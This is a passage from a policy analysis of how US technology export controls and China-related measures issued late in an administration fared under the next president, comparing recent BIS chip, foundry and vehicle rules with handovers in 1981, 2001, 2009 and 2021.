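The freeze did not apply to the December rule because exporters had to comply with parts of it at once and the rest by 31 December 2024. BIS had also extended the comment period to 14 March 2025, which gave the new leadership a convenient opportunity to loosen the rule.

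The memory control was still in place in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS excluded high-bandwidth memory from its new control on data centres by naming the memory's own entry on the control list. This is good evidence that the memory control survived, but it doesn't show whether BIS kept every December provision on tools.

### Duties on chip factories and packagers

After a foundry makes a chip to another company's design, a packager mounts the bare silicon, often with memory, and tests the result. A Chinese company that cannot buy AI chips may try to order its own through a front company in another country, and the foundry may not know what it is making.

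In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors, but it later decided that this warning was too weak. Some chips with fewer transistors exceed the performance limit, customers can misstate what a chip does, and a contract may forbid the foundry from studying the design. A customer could also order pieces with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packager join them.

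*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any processor or other logic chip made with an advanced process belongs to the most restricted class of AI chips. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, and the initial list had 33 approved designers. Designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries could also count as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry had to report to BIS every quarter. For other designers, one of 24 approved packagers could confirm the number of transistors in the finished product.

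The rule caused the largest American technology companies little trouble. NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company were all on the approved list. BIS said the rule responded to companies' requests for clearer guidance. Only a few foundries can make the chips it covers, so few companies had to file the reports.

Among the late rules, the foundry rule is the closest match for the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued both as interim final rules in the same week, with effective dates before the inauguration and compliance dates after it. The new leadership could have stopped either one in the same simple way. But foundries had to start complying on 31 January, when Trump had been president for 11 days, while most of the AI Diffusion Rule would not have applied until he had been in office for 115 days.

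BIS had also relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement to make the foundry rule's presumption matter everywhere. After BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025, foundries still had to treat presumed AI chips as restricted if the chips were going to China or to Chinese-owned companies, but apparently not elsewhere in practice. The foundries' duties were therefore probably weaker for 18 months than the rule's text suggested.

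The new leadership still kept these rules going. Under the original text, designers had to apply for full approval by 13 April 2026 to stay authorized, and even then only for 180 days. Six days before that deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications, and it expected to approve about 20 more designers as a result. The extension helped designers, but it also suggests that BIS meant to keep the scheme, since it was planning for new applications.

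In November 2026 BIS used the remote access rule to tighten the duties. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists foundries, renting and smuggling as the three ways Chinese companies could still get computing power. BIS removed the options of relying on a packager's or a foundry's own word about a chip if the designer or its parent company is in a country that already faced chip licensing. The same applies to the five countries, including Malaysia, to which the remote access rule extended licensing (National Law Review, 2026). BIS also brought back a worldwide license requirement, which now depends on who designed the chip.

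In 2025, a Taiwanese foundry could use an advanced process to make a phone processor designed by a Malaysian start-up and ship it like any other phone part, provided an approved packager certified that the finished chip had too few transistors to be an AI chip. Since 19 November 2026, that certificate has no longer been enough. The start-up can't count as authorized, because Malaysia is not among the countries BIS accepts for that status. Unless BIS puts the start-up on the approved list, the foundry needs a license for every shipment, even to a phone maker in Germany.

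Israeli designers cannot count as authorized either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved. So duties that were light for American companies and most allies in January 2025 now burden some partners.

### Laboratory instruments

BIS issued a much narrower control on 15 January 2025. It covered high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many properties of single cells, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify proteins. BIS feared that a rival could use the large datasets from these machines to gain a military advantage. It also warned that biotechnology combined with AI could make new weapons easier to design.

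Exporters needed a license for every country except close allies, and BIS reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial. The control took effect the next day with no grace period. According to WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025), the freeze was therefore unlikely to affect it, although the new leadership could still revise it. Its status in late 2026 is uncertain, so it adds little to the comparison.

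### Chinese technology in cars

BIS also wrote the connected vehicles rule, which restricts imports and sales inside the United States. Importers may not bring in car communications hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian control. Carmakers may not import or sell cars with communications or automated driving software from such companies. A carmaker that is itself under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with these systems, whoever supplied them. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* explains that the government fears China or Russia could use a car's software to spy on Americans or take control of the vehicle.

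The connected vehicle rule went through a much longer process than the chip controls. BIS asked for information in March 2024, published a proposal in September and issued the final rule in January 2025. The rule was due to take effect on 17 March, so the freeze's postponement clause covered it. But a 60-day delay would have made little difference, because the bans first apply to model year 2027 cars.

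Commerce is applying the rule. Polestar, a carmaker controlled by China's Geely, cannot sell new models in the United States from 2027. Volvo, which is in the same group, has received an authorisation, and Engadget found no clear explanation for the difference. American companies also need permission for some models. Ford has asked to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

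Congress may go further than BIS did. On 2 December 2026 negotiators from both parties and both houses agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would write a ban on Chinese cars into law. The House plans to vote between 9 and 11 December, and the sponsors want the Senate to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026).

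In July a Senate committee approved a version that would have treated any company with more than 15% Chinese ownership as Chinese. That would have included the German carmaker Mercedes-Benz, which is 19.67% owned by two Chinese shareholders. Lawmakers negotiated over the definition with groups representing Mercedes (Dautermann, 2026, *Foley Automotive Update*), and the agreed text sets the limit at 20% until 2030. The limit then falls to 15%, but Commerce must authorise companies that exceed it only because of passive investors, if they pose no security risk.

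This rule would also have been harder for a new administration to cancel than a chip control. ECRA's exemption from public comment requirements covers only actions under that act, and an import ban rests on other laws, so Commerce would probably have had to ask for comment before repealing the rule.

### Proposals that BIS never finished

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make American companies report on their most powerful AI models and computer clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the two thresholds. A company would have had to report if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second with very fast internal connections. By NVIDIA's figures for 16-bit arithmetic, such a cluster would contain about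 100,000 H200s:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

At full speed it would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. Reports would have been due every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to use them to check that the technology was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for foreign adversaries to misuse.

Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that BIS had based the proposal mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day. BIS could still have tried to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, but the policy behind them was gone and the freeze held up the draft rule.

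BIS started another project even later, on 3 January 2025, when it asked the public which drone technologies a future rule on Chinese and other foreign suppliers should cover. Answers were due by 4 March. BIS had not yet proposed a rule, so it could only pass the question to the next administration.

### How quickly BIS repealed a rule on gun exports

BIS issued the firearms export rule on 30 April 2024, six months before the election, so it was not a late rule. Its repeal still shows how the same new leadership treated a Biden control that it disliked and knew how to replace.

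The 2024 rule made it harder to export guns for civilian use. BIS presumed it would refuse some licenses for 36 "high-risk" countries, including Guatemala, Nigeria and Vietnam. The rule also cut the life of a license from four years to one, and required more documents from applicants and notice to Congress of semi-automatic gun exports worth $4 million or more. A final rule effective on 30 September 2025 removed all of these restrictions (Faucette, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Export Rule*).

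BIS rescinded its restrictions on gun exports eight months after the inauguration, compared with 22 months for the AI Diffusion Rule, even though gun exporters were already following the restrictions. For guns, BIS could return to the licensing system it used before April 2024, but it had no agreed replacement for the chip rule.

BIS kept four classifications from its 2024 firearms rule, for semi-automatic rifles, pistols, shotguns and their parts. It later kept parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. Useful definitions and technical provisions seem to survive when the policy they came with is dropped.

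### Scoring the rules

The table below marks each rule on seven features that might help it survive. The marks are judgements, and several could be a step higher or lower.

| Feature | Memory and tools | Factory duties | Biotech instruments | Connected vehicles | AI Diffusion Rule | AI developer reporting | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets China or other rivals and mostly spares friends | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | No | No |
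| Puts little cost on American companies | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | No | No |
| Simple to follow | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Compliance had begun by 20 January 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Extends earlier controls | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Support in both parties | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No | No |
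| Backer in the new team | Unclear | Yes, by 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Outcome | Memory control kept | Kept, then tightened | Uncertain | Kept | Repealed | Never finished | Mostly repealed |

Simplicity does not seem to have helped rules survive. BIS conceded in the December 2024 rule that finely tuned controls tend to be more complex than broad ones, and that rule includes several new classifications and two separate claims of jurisdiction over foreign-made machines. Its memory control still survived. So did the vehicles rule, which requires carmakers to trace their hardware and software through long chains of suppliers. The reporting proposal, which would have had a handful of companies file a quarterly form, was never finalized.

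The firearms rule was repealed even though people already had to comply with it. The factory duties survived, although nobody had to comply with them until after the inauguration. Early compliance might matter more for a rule that makes companies buy equipment or redesign products, because they would then have something to lose from a repeal, whereas gun exporters gained from the repeal of the firearms rule.

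The two factors that best match the outcomes are whether a rule was aimed at China and whether both parties supported it. Every rule with a clear record that survived was mainly about China, and none of the three that failed was. Wilson Sonsini predicted this pattern in January 2025, before the outcomes were known, which makes it more credible than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards. But support from both parties matches the outcomes almost as well and is strongest for the rules about China, so these cases can't separate the effects of the two factors.

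Who bears a rule's burdens may matter just as much. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that when Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it complained that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Those are harms to Americans and friendly countries. An administration's public reasons are not always its real ones, but the comparison with the factory duties supports these. NVIDIA fought the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited its customers around the world. It had much less reason to fight the factory duties, because that rule named it as a trusted designer and left foreign foundries to do the checking.

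The cost explanation doesn't fit the car rule well, though. Ford and other carmakers have had to ask permission to keep selling models that were already in showrooms, yet the rule still stands. Perhaps the permissions made the cost bearable. Carmakers may also have welcomed protection from Chinese competitors, since Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Chinese cars would undercut the American market. The AI Diffusion Rule offered chip companies no such benefit.

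How well each rule fit with earlier controls is harder to judge. Morrison Foerster describes a clear trend since October 2022 towards wider controls on advanced chips, in "fits and starts". The memory control and the factory duties clearly continued that trend. The AI Diffusion Rule continued it only partly, because its limits on friendly countries were a new kind of policy.

A backer in the new administration probably helps a late rule more than anything else, but is also the hardest advantage to identify beforehand. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the remote access rule, supported the factory duties by November 2026, but this does not establish who, if anyone, defended the duties in early 2025. In hindsight, people can easily find a backer for a rule that survived and assume that a rule that failed had none.

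With seven rules and seven features to compare, there is some support for almost any explanation. One rule has an unclear outcome, two were never export controls, and the firearms rule was not late. The same new president also inherited all seven, and he had taken a hard line on Chinese technology in his first term. A president with other priorities might have kept the firearms rule and dropped the car ban. The outgoing officials also chose which rules to finish, and may have abandoned proposals they expected the next administration to kill.

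Whether a rule is still in force is a rough measure of how much policy has changed. BIS can keep a license requirement but relax how it judges applications, as it did with the H200 in January 2026.

None of the rules that targeted China and had support in both parties fell, and none of those that heavily burdened friendly countries lasted. The remote access rule could become an exception to the second pattern, because it burdens companies in Singapore, Brazil and Israel. It should face its first change of president in January 2029.

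## What happened to technology controls issued just before the handovers of 1981, 2001 and 2009?

The rules compared so far all passed from President Biden to President Trump, so what happened to them may reflect one successor's preferences. Three older cases involve other presidents and other goods. In January 1981 President Carter ordered controls on exports of products that American regulators had banned at home, and President Reagan revoked the order 33 days later. In January 2001 President Clinton raised the limits on computer exports, and President George W. Bush kept the new limits and later raised them further. In October 2008 BIS proposed letting companies share controlled technology with their own foreign offices without applying for a license each time, but it never issued a final rule.

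### Carter's order on banned products

In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's sleepwear treated with Tris, a flame retardant that causes cancer. Manufacturers then shipped about 2.4 million of these garments abroad, according to Scherr's *Reagan to U.S. Exporters* (1982). Scherr was a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted tighter controls. Pesticides were a larger trade. In 1976, 30% of American pesticide exports were products that were illegal to use in the United States, according to a GAO estimate that Brownstein cites in *A Policy Aground* (1980).

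In 1978 Congress required exporters of some banned goods to ensure that foreign governments were notified. The Carter administration began work on a broader policy the same year and published a fifth draft for comment in August 1980. About 200 companies, unions and campaign groups replied. Du Pont called the plan "as untimely as it is unwise" because the country was trying to export more, and warned that it could push companies to manufacture abroad. As business lobbyists had expected, the administration put off its decision until after the November election, which Carter lost.

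The government's lawyers also disagreed about whether the president could act. The trade representative's general counsel argued that seven health and safety laws expressly permitted these exports. The Justice Department rejected that view nine days after the election, in *Limitations on Presidential Authority to Control Export of Certain Hazardous Substances* (1980). The department found that those laws only exempted exports from domestic standards, so the president could still restrict the exports under the export control law for reasons of foreign policy.

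By then few people expected the policy to matter. A congressional aide told Brownstein that a Carter order would be "a lame duck action". Robert Harris, who helped lead the drafting, told Multinational Monitor (1980), a magazine critical of large companies, that he still expected an order before the administration left. *Executive Order on Federal Policy* (1981), a legal reprint, records that Carter signed it on 15 January 1981 and that the Federal Register printed it on 19 January.

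The order improved the existing notices to foreign governments, required a yearly summary of American bans, and told agencies to help build international alert systems. It also created a procedure for requiring export licenses for a very small number of "extremely hazardous substances". The government would grant a license only in exceptional cases, when the importing country knew the facts and did not object. Under the August draft, each product would have had to pass reviews by its own regulator, an interagency group and the State and Commerce departments before it went on the list of licensed substances.

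Reagan's trade representative, Bill Brock, said removing obstacles to exports was one of the new administration's highest priorities. Within weeks the administration was abandoning Carter's procedures and commissioning a new study, according to Multinational Monitor's *Reagan to the Rescue* (1981). On 17 February Reagan revoked Carter's order with the one-sentence *Executive Order 12290* (1981), which cited the need for "the minimum regulatory burden". The filing times suggest that this was a small part of a wider campaign against regulation. Officials filed the revocation at 3:18 p.m., a minute after Reagan's *Proclamation 4820* (1981) ended limits on heating and cooling in buildings, and a minute before an order that put all major regulations under White House review.

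Multinational Monitor (1992) blamed the late signature for leaving the order "wide open to a Reagan revocation". Any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but an earlier signature would have given agencies time to choose some substances and start issuing licenses. The order also had no foreign support. Harris said that Japan and the main exporters in western Europe had not backed even the draft.

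The notices that Congress required by law in 1978 were harder to remove. In 1982 Reagan's secretaries of commerce and state proposed ending the notices about individual shipments of chemicals and pesticides, calling them burdensome. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, which ran most of the system, disagreed, and one told Scherr's magazine that it was "not a whole lot" of work. *Prior Informed Consent* (Mehri 1988) concludes that neither Carter nor Reagan achieved a uniform policy on hazardous exports. Before the 1980 election, Representative Michael Barnes, who had sponsored a bill to require licenses, had warned that a presidential order would be quick and flexible but less durable than a law.

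### Clinton's limits on computers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because they could help other countries design nuclear and other advanced weapons. Whether a computer needed a license depended on its speed and its destination, and from 1995 the government sorted countries into four tiers. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which it calculated from the hardware with a fixed formula, much as BIS now calculates TPP.

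The revision of January 2001 was the sixth since 1993. It abolished one tier and tripled the limit for another.

| Tier | Countries | License needed above, before | License needed above, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil, Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Slovenia, most of Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America | 45,000 MTOPS | No limit, as part of Tier 1 |
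| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Vietnam, parts of Central Europe | 28,000 MTOPS, from late February 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS, from 20 March 2001 |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | 6 MTOPS | 6 MTOPS |

In December 2000, a bank in Seoul that wanted a 60,000 MTOPS server had to wait while its supplier got a license. From 19 January 2001, the supplier could ship it without one. From 20 March, an Indian university could buy a 40,000 MTOPS machine without a license, but an Indian nuclear weapons laboratory could not, because a separate policy let the government block a computer of any speed bound for a weapons programme.

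The White House announced the change on 10 January, after a review led by the Defense Department. The review found that buyers could get round a limit on single machines by "clustering", or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that no meaningful control on computer hardware was left. Rudy DeLeon, the deputy secretary of defense, proposed guarding specialised weapons software instead. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), a reporter objected that software crosses borders more easily than computers do. DeLeon and Podesta replied that they meant large programs written for national security work, most of them built on classified data.

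The Defense Department chose 85,000 MTOPS because relatively unskilled people could reach that speed by networking computers that needed no license. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce, told reporters that it equalled 32 Pentium III chips, the processors in ordinary personal computers of the time. This fits Intel's own figure of about 2,630 MTOPS for the fastest Pentium III, which Wagner quotes in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* (2001):

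32 × 2,630 = 84,160

The previous limit, 28,000 MTOPS, equaled the combined performance of about 11 of these chips. The H200, a modern AI chip, performs about 34 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision arithmetic used in weapons simulations. That is roughly 400 times Clinton's limit, although the MTOPS formula would give a somewhat different figure.

### What the 1998 defence act prevented

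The Clinton administration wanted to remove most hardware controls, including those on China and India, but it could not do so without new legislation. The defence authorization act for 1998 required the government to keep using MTOPS to control computer exports to Tier 3 and Tier 4. An exporter had to tell the Commerce Department before sending a computer above a set speed to a Tier 3 country, and the agencies then had ten days to demand a license application. To raise that speed, the president had to report to Congress and then wait, originally for six months. In 2000 the administration asked to shorten the wait to 30 days, and Congress settled on 60.

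Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports* (2001), dated 18 January, gave Congress the required notice. It also removed Lithuania from Tier 3, a change that took 120 days to take effect. The Commerce Department published the rule on 19 January. The merger of the two upper tiers took effect immediately, but the 60-day notice period for Tier 3 ran until 20 March, two months into Bush's presidency.

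When a reporter asked why the announcement was coming just then, John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, said the old six-month wait had put the administration on a six-month review cycle, and the latest review happened to end in January. That is credible, since the previous increase dated from August 2000 and had not yet taken effect. The officials also asked Congress to repeal the 1998 requirements, but said the new administration needed a chance to examine the idea. Podesta said he wanted to brief the incoming team on the Defense Department's study.

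Computer companies had much to gain. According to Reinsch, they made more than half their sales abroad, and markets in Asia were growing fast. Tier 3 accounted for only 5–10% of sales, so he thought freeing Tier 2 would matter more at first.

### The auditors' criticism and Bush's response

The General Accounting Office, as GAO was called until 2004, agreed that MTOPS was out of date. But in December 2000 it criticised the administration for not adequately explaining that year's two increases, and noted that officials had not considered clustering when setting the new levels. It wanted a panel of experts to study alternatives. In March 2001 Susan Westin of the same office told a Senate committee that the justification for the latest increase was also inadequate. According to The Register's *Clinton criticised for relaxing hardware export controls*, she said the president's report to Congress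 had not met the legal requirement to consider every militarily significant use of computers at the new speed and assess the effect on national security.

The new administration therefore had a reason and an opportunity to stop the increase. Some of its members were wary of looser controls, and The Register reported that the administration's concerns had helped delay a Senate bill that would have exempted mass-market computers from export controls. But Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, had told senators at his confirmation hearing that such computers were all over the world and "if we don't sell them, somebody else will".

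Bush let the increase go ahead, although his administration moved to block 90 other late Clinton rules. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of its yearly report on export controls, confirms that the Tier 3 limit rose on 20 March and that Lithuania moved on 19 May, both on schedule. The department justified the new levels by citing better technology and wider foreign supply. It began its own review later in 2001, and in January 2002 Bush raised the Tier 3 limit again, to 190,000 MTOPS.

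By then the controls affected few computer exports. In the 2001 fiscal year the department approved 32 licenses for computers, worth $96.9 million, and refused one, worth $767,000. It returned 39 more applications, most often because the exporter had not needed a license.

### The proposal on transfers within a company

Export controls apply even when a company shares controlled technology internally. An American maker of chip tools may need a license to send controlled designs to engineers at its Singapore subsidiary, and may need another to show the same designs to a foreign employee in California.

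In January 2008 President Bush announced export control reforms. As part of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Administration Regulations* (2008), published on 3 October, proposed a new license exception called Intra-Company Transfer. If BIS approved a parent company's single application, the company and the subsidiaries it controlled would be able to exchange many controlled items for internal use without further licenses.

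IndustryWeek's *NAM Supports Modernized Export Controls* (2008) reported that the National Association of Manufacturers had ranked this exception first among its requests for reform of controls on civilian goods with military uses. But according to Mondaq's *Dual-Use Export Control Developments*, industry had wanted a broad exception like the one for encryption software, and most exporters had reservations about the version that departments negotiated. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes a License Exception for Intra-Company Transfers* (2008) warned that a parent company would have to take on significant commitments to qualify, and Export Law Blog's *Don’t Forget Liechtenstein!* (2008) complained of 23 pages of complex eligibility requirements.

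BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 17 November 2008, 13 days after Barack Obama won the election. *Record of Public Comments* (2008) lists submissions from IBM, DuPont, Sun Microsystems and Tokyo Electron's American company on that last day. The outgoing administration then had only 64 days to read the comments, revise the text and get the departments to agree again, and it left office without issuing a final rule.

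The regulations never included an intra-company exception, so Obama's appointees had nothing to repeal. They began their own overhaul of export controls, and in 2011 BIS created a different exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, which depends mainly on the country receiving the goods. BIS could probably have put the 2008 exception into force without proposing it first, as it often did with other export rules. That might have saved it, though companies might rarely have used an exception with so many conditions.

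### Loosening, industry support and timing

Carter's order and Clinton's rule both appeared in the Federal Register on 19 January, the day before the inauguration. Carter's order lasted less than five weeks, while Clinton's rule stayed in place for a year after he left office, until the new president loosened it further. The publication date alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a control will last.

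Clinton's rule may have lasted because it loosened controls. Companies start selling under a looser rule at once and will defend it, and a new president who tightens it again cannot bring back the machines already shipped. But companies are usually relieved when a president cancels a new restriction. The best evidence for this is that the Bush administration kept the higher limit in 2001 despite GAO's criticism and its own doubts about going further.

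But Reagan and Bush both wanted lighter regulation of business, so each may have kept what he agreed with. No case here shows what a president who strongly favoured controls would do with a late loosening. The 2008 proposal would also have loosened controls, but it came to nothing because nobody had finished it. The December 2024 control on memory chips was a late tightening that the next administration kept.

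Industry support matches the outcomes slightly better than loosening does. Chemical companies fought Carter's order, computer makers had pressed for higher limits, and exporters wanted the 2008 exception but disliked its conditions. But industry usually supports loosening, so three cases are too few to separate their effects.

### How AI chips differ

Clinton's officials gave up on hardware controls because anyone could match a controlled computer by combining 32 ordinary PC chips. Buyers cannot replace AI chips as easily because Chinese alternatives are still weaker. The Commerce Department's 2002 report recommended setting limits just above what a hostile buyer could obtain from foreign sources. If Chinese companies catch up, the same reasoning would justify raising the limits on AI chips, whoever is president.

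Clustering is still a problem for the controls, but BIS now handles it differently. In 2001 officials treated clustering as a reason to raise the limit on each machine. The remote access rule instead counts the combined computing power that data centres supply to Chinese companies. It does not stop a Chinese company from linking many weaker chips in China.

Congress also had more control over computer exports than it now has over AI chip exports. The 1998 act fixed the performance measure in law and imposed a waiting period, so Clinton could not abolish the Tier 3 limit before leaving office, and Bush had two months to reconsider the increase. No statute fixes TPP as the measure for chips or requires a similar wait, so an outgoing administration could remove the chip limits in its last week. The next administration could restore them just as quickly but could not recover the chips sold in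 between.

Industry is more divided now than it was in 2001, when computer makers mostly wanted higher limits. NVIDIA and the head of Anthropic took opposite sides on the AI Diffusion Rule.

The 2008 proposal would have treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one in order to free trade between them. The chip controls use a similar idea to restrict trade, treating a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries as part of the parent.

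## What did the Biden administration do with the China technology measures it inherited in 2021?

When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, he inherited measures against Chinese technology companies, most of which the Trump administration had issued after Trump lost the November election. Biden shared Trump's concern about China but did not always agree with his methods. His administration kept the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List and let a rule on foreign technology supply chains take effect. It rewrote a ban on investing in Chinese military companies and revoked orders against TikTok, WeChat and eight other apps. Biden also inherited a plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, which was still unfinished when Trump returned to office four years later.

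| Measure | Date | Position on 20 January 2021 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders against TikTok and WeChat | 6 August 2020 | Judges had blocked them | Biden revoked them on 9 June 2021 |
| Ban on investing in Chinese military companies | 12 November 2020 | In force, with lawsuits about to begin | Biden rewrote it on 3 June 2021 |
| SMIC on the Entity List | 18 December 2020 | In force | BIS kept the listing |
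| Order against eight more Chinese apps | 5 January 2021 | Not yet applied | Biden revoked it on 9 June 2021 |
| Supply chain rule | 19 January 2021 | Published, due to take effect on 22 March | It took effect on time |
| Order on cloud companies' foreign customers | 19 January 2021 | Needed a Commerce Department rule | Commerce proposed a rule in 2024 but did not finish it |

### SMIC and the Entity List

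Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's top chipmaker, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List in a rule that added 77 names in all. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), BIS cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies support the armed forces, and "evidence of activities" linking SMIC to companies of concern in the Chinese arms industry. BIS did not describe this evidence.

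After the listing, suppliers needed a license to send SMIC anything that American export rules cover. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* (2020) explains that the requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, so selling through a dealer doesn't avoid it.

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology by a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. BIS presumed it would refuse licenses for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and judged everything else case by case. But the rule did not list the uniquely required items. Many machines can make both older and newer chips, so a supplier could argue that such a machine was not uniquely required for the newer ones.

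The Biden administration kept the listing and added restrictions. In June 2021 it put SMIC on its new investment blacklist, and in October 2022 it restricted chipmaking tools for advanced factories across China. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls on foreign-made tools to 16 companies, nine new to the Entity List and seven already on it, according to the Federal Register.

Taking a company off the list is also harder than putting it on. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one. A single department could therefore have kept SMIC on the list. Removals do happen, though slowly. The rule that listed SMIC also removed Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which BIS had listed in February 1997. The unanimity requirement would not stop a president determined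 to remove SMIC, because presidential appointees run all these departments.

### The ban on investing in Chinese military companies

Nine days after the 2020 election, Trump declared a national emergency over American investment in companies that support China's military, and banned Americans from trading shares in those companies. On 13 January 2021 he amended the order to require investors to sell any shares they already held within a year of the company being named under the order.

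The ban covered companies that the Defense Department had listed as "Communist Chinese military companies". Congress had required the list in a 1998 defence act, but the department named no companies until June 2020, when it listed 20. The list had grown to 44 by 14 January 2021, six days before Biden took office. The last nine added included Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, and Luokung, a mapping software company whose shares trade in New York.

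Xiaomi sued, and on 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the restrictions, three days before they would have started (*Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, 2021). The department had explained its decision in a two-page memo that misquoted the law and cited two facts, that Xiaomi was investing heavily in artificial intelligence and 5G and that its chief executive had won an official award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Contreras pointed out that rival phone makers were adopting the same technologies, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award since 2004, including the maker of a popular chili sauce.

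The legal dispute was over the meaning of "affiliated with". The department could list a company that was owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or a government ministry. Its lawyers argued only that Xiaomi was affiliated, and said a company could be affiliated if it shared a "common purpose" with the state. Contreras adopted a narrower meaning that other courts and the department's own regulations used, under which an affiliate is effectively controlled by another body or shares an owner with it. Under the broader meaning, he reasoned, the department could list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use.

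Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but Contreras was "somewhat skeptical" that much security was at stake. The government's lawyer could not name any technology that Xiaomi had passed to the Chinese state. Contreras also noted that the department had not used its power for almost 20 years before "a flurry of designations" in Trump's final days. That description is a little unfair, because the department had named 35 of the 44 companies before January. Still, the late designations weakened the government's case.

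By then the listing had hurt Xiaomi. Its shares had fallen 9.5% by mid-February, cutting its market value by about $10 billion, while the shares of similar companies rose. A large European customer had also pulled out of a planned partnership.

Biden's appointees kept these listings after the inauguration, and government lawyers defended the decision to list Xiaomi. The Defense Department had misspelled Luokung as "Luokong" in its listing, and on 9 March Kathleen Hicks, Biden's deputy secretary of defense, corrected this by writing to Congress that the department had meant Luokung all along. The Treasury had given investors until 27 May to trade shares in companies whose names closely matched a listed one, but it did not reply when Luokung asked whether this covered its shares.

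Luokung won its case on 5 May, three days before its restrictions would have started. The government's lawyer had conceded that "the game is over for the government" if Contreras kept his definition, which he did in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021). The memo on Luokung contained more facts than the one on Xiaomi, such as cooperation agreements with a state mapping centre and a state-owned company, but those agreements were preliminary and had produced no projects. On 11 May the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi* (2021).

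On 3 June Biden replaced Trump's ban, keeping the declaration of emergency but rewriting almost everything based on it. The new list had 59 names, including 26 from the old list, and left out 18 companies that Trump's ban had covered. Only two of those 18 had sued, so the administration dropped many more names than the courts had required.

Under the new legal test, the Treasury, after consulting the State Department, could name any company that operated, or had ever operated, in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, or that owned or belonged to one that did. This is much easier to prove than affiliation with the military. The surveillance category reflected Biden's emphasis on human rights and covered companies such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Covington's *New Executive Order Revises Prohibition on Transactions Involving Publicly Traded Securities* (2021) calls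 the new design a more conventional form of American sanctions, backed by a well-established Treasury process.

The administration explained the change in similar terms, promising a "sustainable and strengthened framework" for such bans in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2021). The old order had also drawn complaints that it was unclear and hard to apply, according to K2 Integrity, a risk consultancy. The new one covered purchases and sales of publicly traded securities, whereas Trump's had covered any "transaction".

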